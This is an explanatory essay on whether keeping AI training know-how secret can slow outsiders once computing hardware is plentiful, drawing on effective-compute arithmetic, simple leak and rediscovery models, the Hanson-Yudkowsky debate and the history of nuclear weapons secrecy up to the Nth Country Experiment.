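# Whether secrecy can contain advanced AI know-how once computer hardware is widely available

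## What would have to be kept secret, and from whom

A handful of companies build the most capable AI systems, and they publish only part of what they know about building them. They do this partly to protect trade secrets. Secrecy might also improve security, because very capable systems may be dangerous in the wrong hands, and others might be unable to build them if only a few organisations knew how. For now, the cost of hardware is a large part of what stops others, because training a leading system takes tens of thousands of specialised chips. But computing tends to get cheaper. If a rival government, a small company or a private individual already owned enough computers, would a lack of knowledge about the methods still stop them from building advanced AI?

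Some forecasters think that keeping the methods secret would be enough to stop outsiders from building advanced AI for a long time, even with hardware widely available. Others expect the methods to leak or outsiders to rediscover them. They disagree partly because they mean different things by "methods", "enough" and "stop".

### What goes into an AI system

Most current AI models are neural networks, programs that turn an input, such as a question, into an output by passing it through layers of simple units joined by connections of varying strength. During training, the program works through examples, and an algorithm slightly adjusts the strengths of the connections after mistakes. The final strengths are stored as numbers called the model weights. Anyone with the file of weights and enough hardware can run the model. A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given time.

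*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) lists three technical inputs to such a model (data, algorithms and computing power) and adds the skilled people who put them together. Data are the examples a model learns from. Computing power, or compute, can mean the number of arithmetic operations used to train or run a model, or the hardware that performs them. The algorithms and much of the skill make up what people in the field call algorithmic insights, or know-how. This covers the methods, designs and practical skill used to build and improve AI systems, but not the finished models. Some know-how can be written up in a paper, but some is tacit knowledge, which people gain by practice, find hard to write down and pass on mainly by working together. An engineer's sense that a training run is about to go wrong would be an example.

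Some of these inputs are easier to withhold than others. Sastry and colleagues point out that data, algorithms and trained models are easy to share, and that one person's use of them doesn't leave less for anyone else. Chips are physical objects from a very concentrated supply chain, so a government can keep them from a particular buyer. Controlling hardware, securing the weights of finished models, and keeping know-how secret are therefore three separate policies, though people often confuse them. An export ban on chips doesn't hide any methods, and guarding a file of weights doesn't stop an engineer who knows the methods from changing jobs. In the case of the owner with enough computers, we assume that hardware control has failed, and the question is how much the secrecy of know-how can do without it.

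Every stage of a model's life involves know-how. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes pretraining as the stage that uses the most compute. Developers feed the model billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of GPUs (graphics processing units, the chips that do most AI work) or similar chips. They need to know how to split a fixed compute budget between a bigger network and more data. An early rule favoured a bigger network. A later rule, called Chinchilla scaling, fits in a sentence and has the two grow in equal proportion. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) calculates that this correction alone cuts the compute needed for a given result by a factor of two to four at the scale of the frontier models of the time.

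Post-training then refines the result, using much less compute but a lot of labour. One well-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge the model's answers and further training rewards the kind they prefer.

Running the finished model is called inference, and it has its own techniques. In speculative decoding, for instance, a small, fast model drafts the next few words and the large model only checks them, so the same chips produce more text. These techniques used to be mostly for saving money, but Bengio and colleagues report that recent gains in ability have come increasingly from post-training and from letting models compute for longer before they answer.

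All of these examples are public, as any example has to be. Whatever the leading companies now hold back may look quite different.

### Know-how and weights

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND of what it would take to protect such insights, excludes model weights and raw data from its definition of an insight.

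A thief who steals the weights of a frontier model immediately has one usable system. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, puts the weights of the top open models at around one terabyte, about what an ordinary external disk holds. The thief can run the model and adapt it with some further training, without spending the hundreds of millions of dollars that Bengio and colleagues estimate it takes to build a leading system from scratch. But the weights contain no instructions for building the next model, and the stolen one will become outdated.

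Stolen know-how, by contrast, gives the thief no system on the day of the theft, but it lets them build successive generations of systems. For this reason, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consider some insights more valuable strategically than any single model. They give the example of someone who had obtained reinforcement learning from human feedback before its inventors published it. That person would have had nothing to deploy, but could have improved every language model they trained from then on. However, a training recipe is worth little to someone without the compute, data and engineers to carry it out, unless they can sell it to a buyer who has them.

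A company can keep weights on a few guarded servers, but know-how is spread across code, documents, chat messages and people's heads. A valuable insight may take up tens of thousands of lines of code, or be short enough to learn from a conversation overheard at a party. The standard remedy is compartmentalisation, which means giving each person only the information their work requires.

Know-how and weights are not entirely separate. Access to the weights can reveal some of the methods used to produce them, so a company that releases an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone may download, also gives away a little know-how. Outsiders can also give their own model some of another model's abilities through distillation, which means training it on the other model's outputs. This requires access to those outputs, but not to the weights or the methods. Bengio and colleagues note that distillation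 needs an existing model to learn from and so cannot by itself advance the frontier.

An outsider can also find a secret method without any leak from those who hold it. This independent rediscovery ends the secret as thoroughly as theft does, and security measures can't prevent it.

### What a secret method is worth in chips

There is a standard way to put methods and hardware on one scale. Ho and colleagues count one method as twice as good as another if it reaches the same result with half the compute. Algorithmic progress, in this sense, is improvement in methods that lowers the compute needed for a given level of performance. Multiply the compute someone has by the efficiency of their methods and the product is their effective compute:

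E = C × A

Here C is the compute and A is the efficiency of the methods, relative to a reference year in which A = 1. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use the same product, effective compute, to calculate how many copies of a model one can run. They divide it by what one copy needs.

For a numerical case, take an example from *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), which assumes that methods become about three times as efficient each year, hence roughly ten times in two years. With training time held constant, one can count C in chips:

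- Methods of 2022: 10,000 chips × 1 = 10,000
- Methods of 2024: 1,000 chips × 10 = 10,000

Secrecy holds down an outsider's A without changing their C. If the methods of 2023 and 2024 had never got out, an outsider in 2024 would still have needed 10,000 chips to match an insider with 1,000. On this accounting, a secret method multiplies the hardware an outsider needs, here by ten. An outsider with enough chips can still match the insider, but one with few chips cannot, at least until they can get more. Much of the argument about secrecy is about how large this multiple is and how long it lasts.

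One weak spot in the accounting that matters for secrecy is that A is not really a constant. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained small models of two designs, the transformer that underlies most current systems and an older one called the LSTM. The transformer was about 8 times as efficient at reaching an easy performance target and 29 times as efficient at reaching a harder one, which took more compute. Know-how of this kind is worth more to the owner of a large cluster than to a hobbyist, and an outsider who lacks it is at a greater disadvantage the closer they try to get to the frontier.

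Besides, Ho and colleagues measured only pretraining. It is far from obvious that extra chips can always make up for a missing post-training method. Perhaps no affordable amount of additional pretraining would have given a developer what training on human feedback did. In that case, keeping the method secret would have prevented other developers from matching the result, rather than just making it more expensive.

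### Enough hardware for what?

"Widely available hardware" can mean three things, and the amounts involved are thousands of times apart.

A frontier model that took 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs to train can run on a cluster of only a few, according to Barnett. Someone with this much hardware doesn't need to know secret training methods, only to get a good set of weights, through open release or theft. A few GPUs can run only a small number of copies, while a large company runs a great many.

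Independent rediscovery requires enough hardware to experiment with methods, and that amount has been surprisingly modest. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogues 36 pretraining innovations used in two open-weight model families, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimates the computing resources each took to develop. A limit of eight H100s (a data-centre GPU made by Nvidia) would have ruled out only about half of them. The first transformer models were trained on a single machine with eight older chips. These figures leave out failed attempts, and often the later work of checking that an idea still holds at large scale, so the true totals were higher. The hardware used to develop a typical innovation has also roughly doubled each year, and if that continues, the median in 2028 will be around 1,000 H100s.

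Pretraining a frontier model takes tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, and most of the world's AI computing power is still in relatively few large data centres.

These three kinds of plenty can arrive years apart. Suppose methods keep improving threefold a year and chips do not improve. A training run that needs 10,000 chips today would fit on eight in about six and a half years, but only for someone who had the new methods, and secrecy is meant to keep those from spreading. The owner of those eight chips would also only match today's frontier, not the frontier of that later year.

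*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) illustrates the same point with three imaginary developers, who have large, medium and small budgets. As efficiency improves, the large developer reaches a given capability first. By the time the medium one reaches it, the large one has moved well beyond it, and the small one has not yet reached it. Secrecy, where it works, lengthens the lead time, which is the interval between a first developer reaching a capability and an outsider matching it.

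### Which outsiders, and for how long?

A rival state is the hardest outsider to keep secrets from. It can spy, and it may already have chips, data and trained engineers, and lack only the method. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues grade attackers on a scale from one person with a few days and up to $1,000 to a thousand specialists with years and up to $1 billion. Only a handful of states can mount operations at the top of this scale.

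A rival company may have much the same hardware and talent. Most companies won't commit burglary, but they can hire away a competitor's staff, study its product and run their own experiments.

The recipe for a giant pretraining run is of little use to small groups, such as a start-up, a university laboratory or a criminal gang, while they cannot afford the run. But post-training and inference methods are cheap to apply, so a small team can use them to get more out of an open-weight model, and an individual can do some of this too. An individual who owned a frontier-sized cluster would still lack the tacit knowledge that colleagues share, and the missing know-how might be a bigger obstacle for that person than for anyone else.

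How long a secret needs to last also depends on who is keeping it. A company may want a lead of a few months, enough to release a product first or to test a risky system before competitors have an equivalent. The secret can eventually leak without defeating that purpose, provided newer methods have replaced it by then. A government might want years of delay to prepare defences or negotiate with a rival. The secret then has to survive staff turnover, espionage and rediscovery for years, while outsiders acquire more hardware.

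Permanent denial requires much more. No outsider may ever obtain or rediscover the method, however cheap experiments become, and nobody can recall an idea once it is out. Barnett lists continued algorithmic progress among developments that are "almost impossible" to reverse. A policy that keeps hobbyists a decade behind could therefore meet its own goal and still fail to hold off a rival state for a year.

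## The arguments for and against containment by secrecy

Millions of people can program. They learned on ordinary computers from free documentation, and no government could take the skill back. Far fewer people know how to train a frontier model, and most of them learned it at one of a few companies, on clusters of chips that hardly any private person could afford. Someone who believes in containment doesn't need the millions to forget how to program. They need the rarer skill to stay rare, and that takes four claims:

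1. Few people have the know-how, and outsiders can't get it from books.
2. Companies or governments can stop those few from passing it on.
3. Outsiders won't work it out for themselves in the time that matters.
4. Extra hardware won't make up for the lack of it.

If all four are true, outsiders stay behind however many chips they own. An opponent has to refute only one.

### The case for containment

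The know-how is rare partly because practice is expensive. An engineer can read about how a training run on 50,000 chips goes wrong, but only a few employers can offer the experience of fixing one. Secrecy would add to a delay that exists even for published ideas. The philosopher Nick Bostrom points out in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) that copying and implementing an idea takes time and effort, so whoever had it first may enjoy a temporary monopoly even without secrecy.

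Advanced AI know-how may also become rarer outside the companies that develop it. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews with AI researchers about what companies would do with models that can do AI research themselves. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer, half expected companies to keep such models internal, and only 20% expected a public release. If companies do keep them internal, insiders will learn new methods from systems that outsiders never get to use. The interviewees also named pressures against secrecy, including the money to be made from selling these capabilities, insiders who leak milestones, and a culture of boasting.

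Companies can plausibly prevent leaks, mainly because they have few people to watch. An employer can vet fifty people, pay them well and monitor them far more closely than a government can monitor every programmer in a country.

Bostrom gives a reason to think that secrecy makes rediscovery hardest for small outsiders. If nobody shares anything, each developer has to make every necessary discovery in-house, so a group's chance of success grows faster than its size. Suppose, for illustration, that a working system needs ten separate discoveries. A small group with a 50% chance of making each one has a 0.1% chance of making all ten, while a larger group with a 90% chance at each has a 35% chance. If nine of the ten were public, the small group's chance would rise to 50%, and there may be hundreds of small groups. Bostrom expects openness to help small groups most when hardware is already plentiful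 and a single final insight is missing. For those who believe in containment, this is a good reason to stop publishing before chips become cheap.

The claim about hardware is harder to defend in general, because many methods only save compute. It holds best for any post-training methods that extra pretraining can't replace.

Defenders of secrecy can also argue that it only needs to last a short time. In a 2011 paper on AI arms races, Shulman and Armstrong consider an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems design their successors and progress speeds up enormously. A state that had such systems to itself for a few months might end up many technological generations ahead of its rivals. If so, a secret kept for half a year could decide the outcome, even if it got out later. But rivals can follow the same reasoning. Shulman and Armstrong expect states that distrust one another to push their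 own AI research hard, and more research outside the secret project makes rediscovery more likely.

### Which effort has to be large?

People sometimes argue that containment works "if the effort is large-scale", which could mean the effort to build the AI or the effort to hide it.

If building advanced AI takes a large project, a hobbyist with the right chips would lack the organisation to use them, and even a leaked method would not help much. A large project is also harder to hide from the people trying to contain it. *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015) surveys proposals for dealing with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across a wide range of tasks. It notes that several authors think AGI is easier to develop unnoticed than nuclear weapons, but argues that cutting-edge research tends to need major investments, which even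 fairly modest surveillance might detect.

However, this supports containment only against small outsiders, because a rival state or a big company can staff a large project of its own. A project that needs a thousand people is also harder to keep secret, since any of them might talk.

The usual model for a large effort to hide AI is Los Alamos, the town built for the American atomic bomb project. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* describes separated working groups, government-run housing for scientists and their families, and close monitoring of all communication with the outside world. Such measures would make any given insider less likely to pass a method on, but would have no effect on a foreign laboratory running its own experiments.

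To slow rediscovery as well, the effort has to reach outsiders. The most detailed scheme in Sotala and Yampolskiy's survey is a treaty proposed by Wilson. It would require states to regulate, or even temporarily prohibit, any research that a body of experts judged to raise a "reasonable level of concern". It would also provide for oversight of scientific publications. Shulman and Armstrong thought that verifying an agreement on AI would require "incredibly intrusive monitoring" of scientists and computers throughout the participating countries. Such a regime would rely mainly on controlling research and hardware, with secrecy of methods playing only a minor part.

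The two meanings also conflict, because if building AI requires a larger project, fewer outsiders can attempt it but there are more insiders to guard. Containment works best if the project is too big for outsiders to repeat but small enough to watch, and it isn't clear that such a size exists. Compartmentalisation is the obvious solution, since a project may employ thousands of people while only a few dozen know how the parts fit together.

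### The case against

Critics of containment first argue that AI research needs few resources. Nuclear weapons require rare materials and large, recognisable equipment, but Shulman and Armstrong write that "AI research can proceed with only skilled researchers and computing hardware". Once hardware is widely available, skilled researchers are the only remaining requirement.

Shulman and Armstrong were explaining why a treaty would be hard to verify, and they did not say how skilled the researchers would have to be or what they would have to know. If a good doctorate in machine learning is enough, thousands of people qualify and secrecy would protect little, but far fewer qualify if the work takes years of experience inside a frontier company. Nobody could have had that experience in 2011, because no company was training anything like today's models.

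Cogliati notes in the forum post *Is it possible to prevent AGI?* that almost any computer from the past decade with 4 GiB of memory can run a language model that holds a passable conversation. The post cites one estimate that AGI would run on a single high-end gaming graphics card, and another that a home computer from 1995 would be enough. If such estimates are right, the hardware is already everywhere and only knowledge remains to be restricted. Cogliati thinks restricting information is even harder than restricting hardware.

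The estimates are guesses, and they concern running a finished system, not training one. In a note added later, Cogliati concedes that low-end personal computers can't train such a conversational model at all, and that better ones would need smaller models, carefully chosen data and about a decade. Since the know-how at issue is mostly about training, this makes the example much weaker.

The claim that information is harder to restrict than hardware is better supported. Sotala and Yampolskiy cite the writer Gwern Branwen's argument that nobody could build a chip factory in secret, which makes the few that exist easy to regulate. Even so, Anthony Berglas, who had proposed limiting the power of processors, later told them that he no longer believed anyone could restrict hardware effectively. Methods would be even harder to restrict, because there are no factories to inspect. But they could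 still stay secret for two years, which would be enough for some purposes.

Ideas also spread when staff and interns move between organisations, which Bostrom considers an important route. Secrecy makes recruitment harder too, because researchers like to work where they can publish. Publications show future employers what they can do, and Bostrom suspects that the most capable young researchers care most about this. A company that hides everything may lose the people who would have made its next discoveries.

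This last point looks weaker now. When Bostrom wrote, researchers at the leading companies regularly presented their latest work at conferences. Those companies now keep much more of their work secret, but they have still been able to hire. Good pay and access to enormous computing clusters seem to make up for publishing less. The movement of staff, however, remains a problem.

Trade-secret law gives companies some protection against theft, but they can't sue outsiders who discover the same thing by honest means. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) quotes legal scholars who describe independent invention and reverse engineering as "crucial limitations" on the social costs of trade secrecy.

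### Giving up the research instead

If knowledge can't be contained once it exists, one response is not to produce it. Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, proposed this for genetics, nanotechnology and robotics in *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000). He thought these technologies were in one respect more dangerous than nuclear weapons, which had required rare materials and protected information. The new technologies would need no large facilities, and "knowledge alone will enable the use of them". He wrote that ideas can be copied freely and can't be taken back once they are out. So he called for "relinquishment", meaning limits on the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge.

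Joy's precedent was the American decision to abandon biological weapons. By his account, the government realised that creating such weapons would take an enormous effort, but that rogue states or terrorists could then easily duplicate them. AI may likewise take a large project to build the first time but much less to repeat, so the size of the first project may not keep it safely in a few hands. Finished model weights fit this pattern because copying them takes almost no effort. Know-how fits it less well, because someone who repeats the work still needs engineers and practice.

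Joy's remedy also conflicts with secrecy. Inspectors have to see what laboratories are doing to check that nobody is pursuing forbidden research, and Joy accepted that this would clash with companies' wish to protect proprietary information. A government that wanted a treaty but also wanted to keep the methods secret would need inspectors it trusted with them.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil shared Joy's fears but rejected a broad ban. In *Promise and Peril* (2000), he argued that abandoning whole fields would drive the work underground, where the least responsible practitioners would have a monopoly on the expertise. Nanotechnology, his main example, consisted of many projects with different goals, so no one could shut it down centrally. He preferred "fine-grained relinquishment". Researchers might agree never to build machines that can copy themselves in the natural environment, or they might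 make self-copying machines fetch the codes for copying from a secure central server. The server design keeps the codes secret but leaves the science open. Its nearest equivalent in AI is a company that sells access to a model but keeps the weights on its own machines.

Sotala and Yampolskiy agree with Kurzweil on broad bans. They found no precedent for the lasting abandonment of a general, multi-use technology like AGI, and they report James Hughes's argument that outlawing a technology merely moves it to other countries.

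Joy and Kurzweil agreed that dangerous knowledge would spread once it was found. Neither gave much thought to knowledge that takes years of practice and a lot of equipment to use, as frontier AI know-how does today. Joy's forecast has been wrong on this point for 26 years, because the most capable AI still needs very large facilities. If hardware became plentiful, the world would look more like the one he described.

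### A few deep ideas or many small ones

How well a secret can be kept depends partly on what kind of secret it is. In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued online about whether a single AI project could leave the rest of the world behind, and their exchange later appeared as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). Hanson opened with an imaginary company called UberTool, which makes tools for improving its own tools. It keeps the main improvements to itself until its costs are so low that it can take over most industries. Hanson asked what it would take to convince an investor that this could work.

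The nearest real case Hanson knew was Douglas Engelbart, who understood earlier than almost anyone what computers could do for the people who build them. In 1968 his team showed a thousand computer professionals the first mouse they had ever seen, along with hypertext and video conferencing. The team did not take over anything. It lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Hanson doubted that the outcome would have been much different even if Engelbart had traveled forward in time and seen modern tools. He thought most tools require a few key insights and also "thousands of small insights" that usually build up across a large community of makers and users.

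He then listed factors that affect how far the best competitor gets ahead. The gap grows if quality depends on a few crucial choices, which he called lumpy design. It shrinks if information leaks, and further if competitors share standards, because they can understand and use what leaks. He thought leakier information was the main reason farming and industry had produced less dominant winners than earlier transitions. Yudkowsky agreed with the whole list. He added that competitors with very different designs benefit less from shared standards, so a leaked method may be of little use to them, and that people who believe they are racing for a single grand prize will share less than ordinary scientists do. But he gave the most weight to "recursivity", the speed at which a project's output feeds back into the project. If a leading AI speeds up its own development, outsiders can fall further behind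 even while they copy.

If a few deep ideas matter most, each may be short enough to explain over dinner, and one leak could close most of the gap. Such ideas might be very hard to find independently, or they might only look hard until somebody tries. *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?* (Zhao, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models could rediscover a well-known algorithm after their memory of it had been suppressed by a technique called unlearning. The models recovered slightly more than half of the algorithms, mostly those with a simple structure or core idea. Some of the successes may have been partly memory, because unlearning doesn't remove every trace of what a model knows. But the models date from April 2026 or earlier, and their successors may do better. If the result carries over to AI methods, simple ideas are especially hard to keep secret,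 because they are easy both to pass on and to rediscover. It also suggests that outsiders can now use AI systems to help look for them.

If progress comes from thousands of small insights instead, one leak gives away very little. A thief would need a huge number of documents, or the people who wrote them. But each insight is easier to rediscover, and outsiders don't need to find the same ones, since a different set of small improvements may add up to the same performance. Secrecy would then fail gradually, with outsiders staying some distance behind for as long as insiders kept finding new improvements. Secrecy would also make the insiders' work harder. If small insights build up across a large community, as Hanson says, a company that leaves the community has to find more of them by itself.

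Later events have not fully supported either man. After a live rematch in 2011, Hanson wrote in *Debating Yudkowsky* that most AI successes come when hardware gets cheap enough to apply old methods more vigorously, and that new architecture deserves only small credit. His emphasis on hardware has held up well. But he had also been hopeful about Cyc, a project to give a computer common sense by entering huge numbers of facts by hand, which Yudkowsky had dismissed. A retrospective, *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, calls Yudkowsky "obviously right" about Cyc, since modern systems don't need to import anything from it.

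Current models appear to rest on both kinds of insight. The transformer is a compact idea that brought a large gain, while the pretraining innovations that Barnett catalogued look much more like the accumulation of small improvements that Hanson describes. The transformer has been public from the start. If what companies now hold back is mostly such small improvements, secrecy should hold up fairly well against a single leak but rather poorly against a patient, well-equipped competitor. This is a guess, because outsiders could not tell whether a company had an unpublished idea as important as the transformer.

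### Three rough models

Three simple models show how the number of insiders, the number of outsiders and the price of computing affect how long a secret lasts. Their rates are assumptions, so the pattern of the results matters more than the exact figures.

Start with leaks. Suppose that each insider has a 0.1% chance per year of passing the secret on, independently of everyone else. With n insiders, the probability that the secret survives for t years is

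(1 − 0.001)^(n × t)

| Insiders | Survives 1 year | Survives 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 95% | 61% |
| 1,000 | 37% | less than 0.01% |

On this model, the chance that a secret survives depends only on n × t, the number of person-years of exposure. It falls to one in two after about 693 person-years. A thousand insiders reach that total in eight months, while fifty take almost fourteen years, so compartmentalisation is extremely valuable.

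Real leaks are not independent, though. Suppose nobody ever leaks at nine companies in ten, while each employee at the tenth has a 1% chance of leaking per year. The average is still 0.1%, but a randomly chosen company with 1,000 insiders now has a 90% chance of keeping its secret for a year, instead of 37%. A break-in to a shared server, however, can expose a method however few people know it, and a 5% yearly chance of one would cut the probability that fifty insiders keep a secret for ten years from 61% to 36%. People who leave still know the secret, so turnover also increases the number who could leak it. If ten of the fifty leave each year and ten newcomers learn the secret, the ten-year figure falls to 39% even without break-ins.

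The model also doesn't allow for partial leaks. A former employee's account of a method, for example, may omit the tacit knowledge that makes it work.

The same arithmetic applies to rediscovery. If each capable outside group has a 10% chance per year of finding the method, the probability that none of m groups finds it within a year is 0.9^m, which is 59% for 5 groups and 0.5% for 50. Cheaper hardware lets more groups run the necessary experiments. Internal discipline does little to help. With fifty insiders and five outside groups, the chance that the secret is still safe falls to 50% after about 1.2 years. If the insiders never leaked, this would take about 1.3 years.

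Outside groups share ideas, however, which can make rediscovery less or more likely. They read the same papers and hire from the same universities, so fifty groups may be following only five distinct lines of thought. If groups on the same line succeed or fail together, the chance that the secret lasts a year goes back up to 59%. If they pool partial results instead, they may get there sooner than any of them would alone. Each group's 10% chance of rediscovery is also unlikely to stay constant. It should rise as public research gets closer to the secret, and it may jump when a product shows that a solution exists. A group that rediscovers a method may also keep it secret, so that only two organisations have it.

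The last model concerns substitution, where an outsider never learns the secret but waits until computing is cheap enough to do without it. Let the secret be worth a factor k in compute, so that the outsider needs k times as much as an insider for the same result. Their budget is fixed, but cheaper hardware and better public methods multiply what it buys by g each year. After t years it buys g^t times as much, and they reach the insider's present level when g^t = k. The delay is therefore

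t = ln k / ln g

If each year public methods become three times as efficient and a given sum buys 1.4 times as much computing, g is 3 × 1.4 = 4.2. A secret worth a factor of 10 then delays the outsider by 1.6 years, and a secret worth a factor of 60 by 2.9 years. Making a secret six times as valuable less than doubles the delay because the outsider's gains compound each year.

But secrecy affects g as well as k. If every new method stayed secret, only the hardware factor of 1.4 would remain, and a secret worth a factor of 10 would last 6.8 years. Withholding methods across the whole field could therefore achieve far more than one company hiding one trick. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026), which models how developers with small budgets catch up with the frontier, reaches a compatible conclusion. Progress that leading companies keep to themselves could slow these developers substantially, but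 in the long run they continue to catch up unless shared progress in methods falls to zero.

The value of k also depends on the target. The transformer's advantage over the older LSTM design grew from a factor of 8 to a factor of 29 as the target got harder, which at g = 4.2 lengthens the delay from 1.4 years to 2.3. The formula also measures only the time an outsider needs to reach the insider's current position. The insider will have advanced by then, and k will have grown if they kept adding secrets.

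If no amount of extra pretraining can replace a method, k is undefined for that method. Cheaper chips will not help an outsider in that case, and the only ways to get the method are through a leak or by rediscovering it.

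## What the history of nuclear secrets shows

The atomic bomb is the main historical case for containment. The United States tested the first one in 1945 and tried hard to keep the methods to itself. Eighty years later, only nine states have nuclear weapons, as Allison and Herzog (2025) note in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, and no private group is known to have built one. If secrecy is the reason, it might also contain AI know-how. But even a perfect bomb design is useless without fissile material (plutonium or highly enriched uranium), and a country that wants some usually has to build an industry to make it. The value of the precedent therefore depends on how much of the slow spread was due to secrecy and how much to the difficulty of getting the material.

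### Spies in the Manhattan Project

The Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme to build the bomb, employed tens of thousands of people, and its managers told most of them as little as possible. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, drawing on the historian Alex Wellerstein, lists three aims of the security system. The first two were to keep out enemy spies and allied spies, especially Soviet ones. The third was to prevent the project's own scientists from seeing the whole picture, and politicians and the public from learning that the project existed. The system achieved all of this except keeping out Soviet spies. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, was particularly worried that Congress would discover the budget and cut it off. He later argued that his security staff had concentrated on leaks and indiscretions rather than on finding disloyal people.

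Fewer than one employee in a thousand spied for the Soviet Union. But some of the spies held senior positions, and compartmentalisation can't hide a design from the people working on it. Klaus Fuchs, a German refugee physicist in the British team at the Los Alamos laboratory, had helped to design the core of the plutonium bomb. Ted Hall, a physicist aged nineteen, offered his services to a Soviet representative in New York. Because both men passed on the design, Soviet leaders could be more confident that it wasn't American disinformation. Other spies supplied details of the plants that made the fissile material. *Notes on Dark Sun* cites a Soviet physicist who found about 10,000 pages of reports in the safes of the department that handled atomic espionage.

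*Knowing Machines*, in a chapter MacKenzie wrote with Graham Spinardi, describes how Soviet designers decided to copy the American bomb because that seemed safer than relying on their own design. The copy still took them four years, slightly longer than the original had taken. When Yuli Khariton, the chief designer, asked for 70 people, officials wanted to know why he needed so many, and he eventually needed many times that number. He later said that the information from Fuchs had not substantially reduced the experimental work, since his staff had to repeat all the calculations and experiments.

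Historians disagree about how much time the spies saved the Soviet Union. David Holloway estimates that it could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without them, two to three years later than it did. Michael Gordin points out that the Soviet scientists laboriously checked everything they received. He thinks it is an open question whether they saved any time at all, although they "surely saved much uncertainty". *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* leans towards Holloway's estimate because checking a design is normally easier than inventing one, but it regards his figure as a subjective guess.

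Even three years is short compared with the decades that most countries have gone without the bomb, but it could still have mattered a great deal. In 1948, when Stalin feared American intervention, he refused to support a North Korean invasion of the South. In 1950 he agreed, partly because he believed that Soviet nuclear weapons would deter the Americans.

### The Smyth Report

The estimates cover only what the spies added to the large amount of information the Soviet Union could get openly. On 11 August 1945, five days after the bombing of Hiroshima, the US government published an official history of the project by Henry Smyth. It described in general terms how to produce the fissile materials and how a gun-type bomb works, by firing one piece of uranium into another. It left out implosion, the more difficult method used in the plutonium bomb, in which explosives squeeze the core from all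 sides.

Groves, who had enforced the Manhattan Project's secrecy, approved publication of the Smyth Report, the U.S. government's official account of the bomb's development. Officials thought that a democratic public ought to know about the bomb, and that the Soviet Union would soon discover most of what the report contained anyway. A single approved account would also show thousands of former employees what they could talk about. Groves feared that without one, many would make unvetted disclosures.

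Groves cared most about keeping advanced technical details secret, while his critics thought that even a general outline of the American programme would save a rival a lot of time. Gordin considers the critics "more right than wrong" for the late 1940s. Soviet managers used the Smyth Report as a checklist of problems to solve in separating uranium isotopes, and as a textbook for the thousands of engineers they had drafted into the work. They also learned from it that both plutonium and uranium had worked, so they could safely concentrate on one.

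Dropping the atomic bombs unavoidably revealed the most useful fact about them, which was that they worked. Before Hiroshima, the Soviet government was not convinced that a bomb was feasible enough to justify spending on the American scale. Immediately afterwards, it expanded a modest research effort into an all-out programme. Britain's first test in 1952 helped persuade France that countries other than the superpowers could have the bomb.

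An AI company that announces what a new model can do, but not how it trained the model, is taking roughly Groves's side of this argument. Competitors learn that the result is possible, and often how much money it took, so they know which problem is worth spending their own money on. To prevent this, the company would have to keep the model itself secret, which would mean not selling it.

### Secret from birth

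Secrecy normally covers information that a government or company already holds. But American atomic energy law, which dates from 1946, classifies most information about nuclear explosives no matter who develops it, according to *Postshot Activities of the Nth Country Experiment* (Dobson, Selden and Frank, 1969), an account of a weapons-design exercise. People call such information "born secret" because no official has to classify it first. On this reading, a physicist who works out a bomb design at home from library books has produced a government secret.

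The born-secret rule restricts information about nuclear weapons even when someone works it out independently, which trade-secret law permits. The rule faced its best-known test in 1979, when *The Progressive*, a radical American magazine, wanted to publish an article by Howard Morland about how the hydrogen bomb works. Morland had no access to secrets and relied on conjecture. The government went to court, and a judge blocked publication for about six months. Then a newspaper printed a letter containing much the same information, and the government dropped the case. The magazine published the article, and no higher court decided whether the rule was compatible with freedom of the press.

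According to MacKenzie and Spinardi, the attempt to stop Morland's article backfired by drawing attention to it and in effect confirming some of his guesses, which readers could otherwise have dismissed. Collecting information about the hydrogen bomb became a libertarian cause. A student working for the American Civil Liberties Union then found a detailed 1956 weapons report, declassified by mistake, on the open shelves of the Los Alamos library.

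A similar rule for AI would have the same weakness. Unless the discoverer cooperates, the government can't suppress a rediscovery without revealing that it is probably correct. The rule also wouldn't bind laboratories in other countries. Within the country, though, it might deter many people who, unlike Morland, don't want to fight the government in court.

### The Nth Country Experiment

By the 1960s a great deal of physics relevant to nuclear weapons had been published. In May 1964 Livermore, the second American weapons laboratory, tested what someone could do with it by asking two physicists with new doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, to design a nuclear weapon without secret information. The experiment was named for the "Nth country", meaning whichever country might get the bomb next. Robert Selden joined them in March 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year.

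The three had specialised in other kinds of physics. *Summary Report of the Nth Country Experiment* (Frank, 1967) includes their own accounts of what they knew at the start. Selden knew nothing about explosives except that TNT was one.

They could read anything unclassified and ask the laboratory for computing and the results of experiments. They had to submit all technical questions in writing to a committee, which answered only what they had asked, so that nobody could give away an answer through a facial expression. They were to assume that any material could be made into any shape, and they didn't have to produce plutonium, find suppliers or machine parts.

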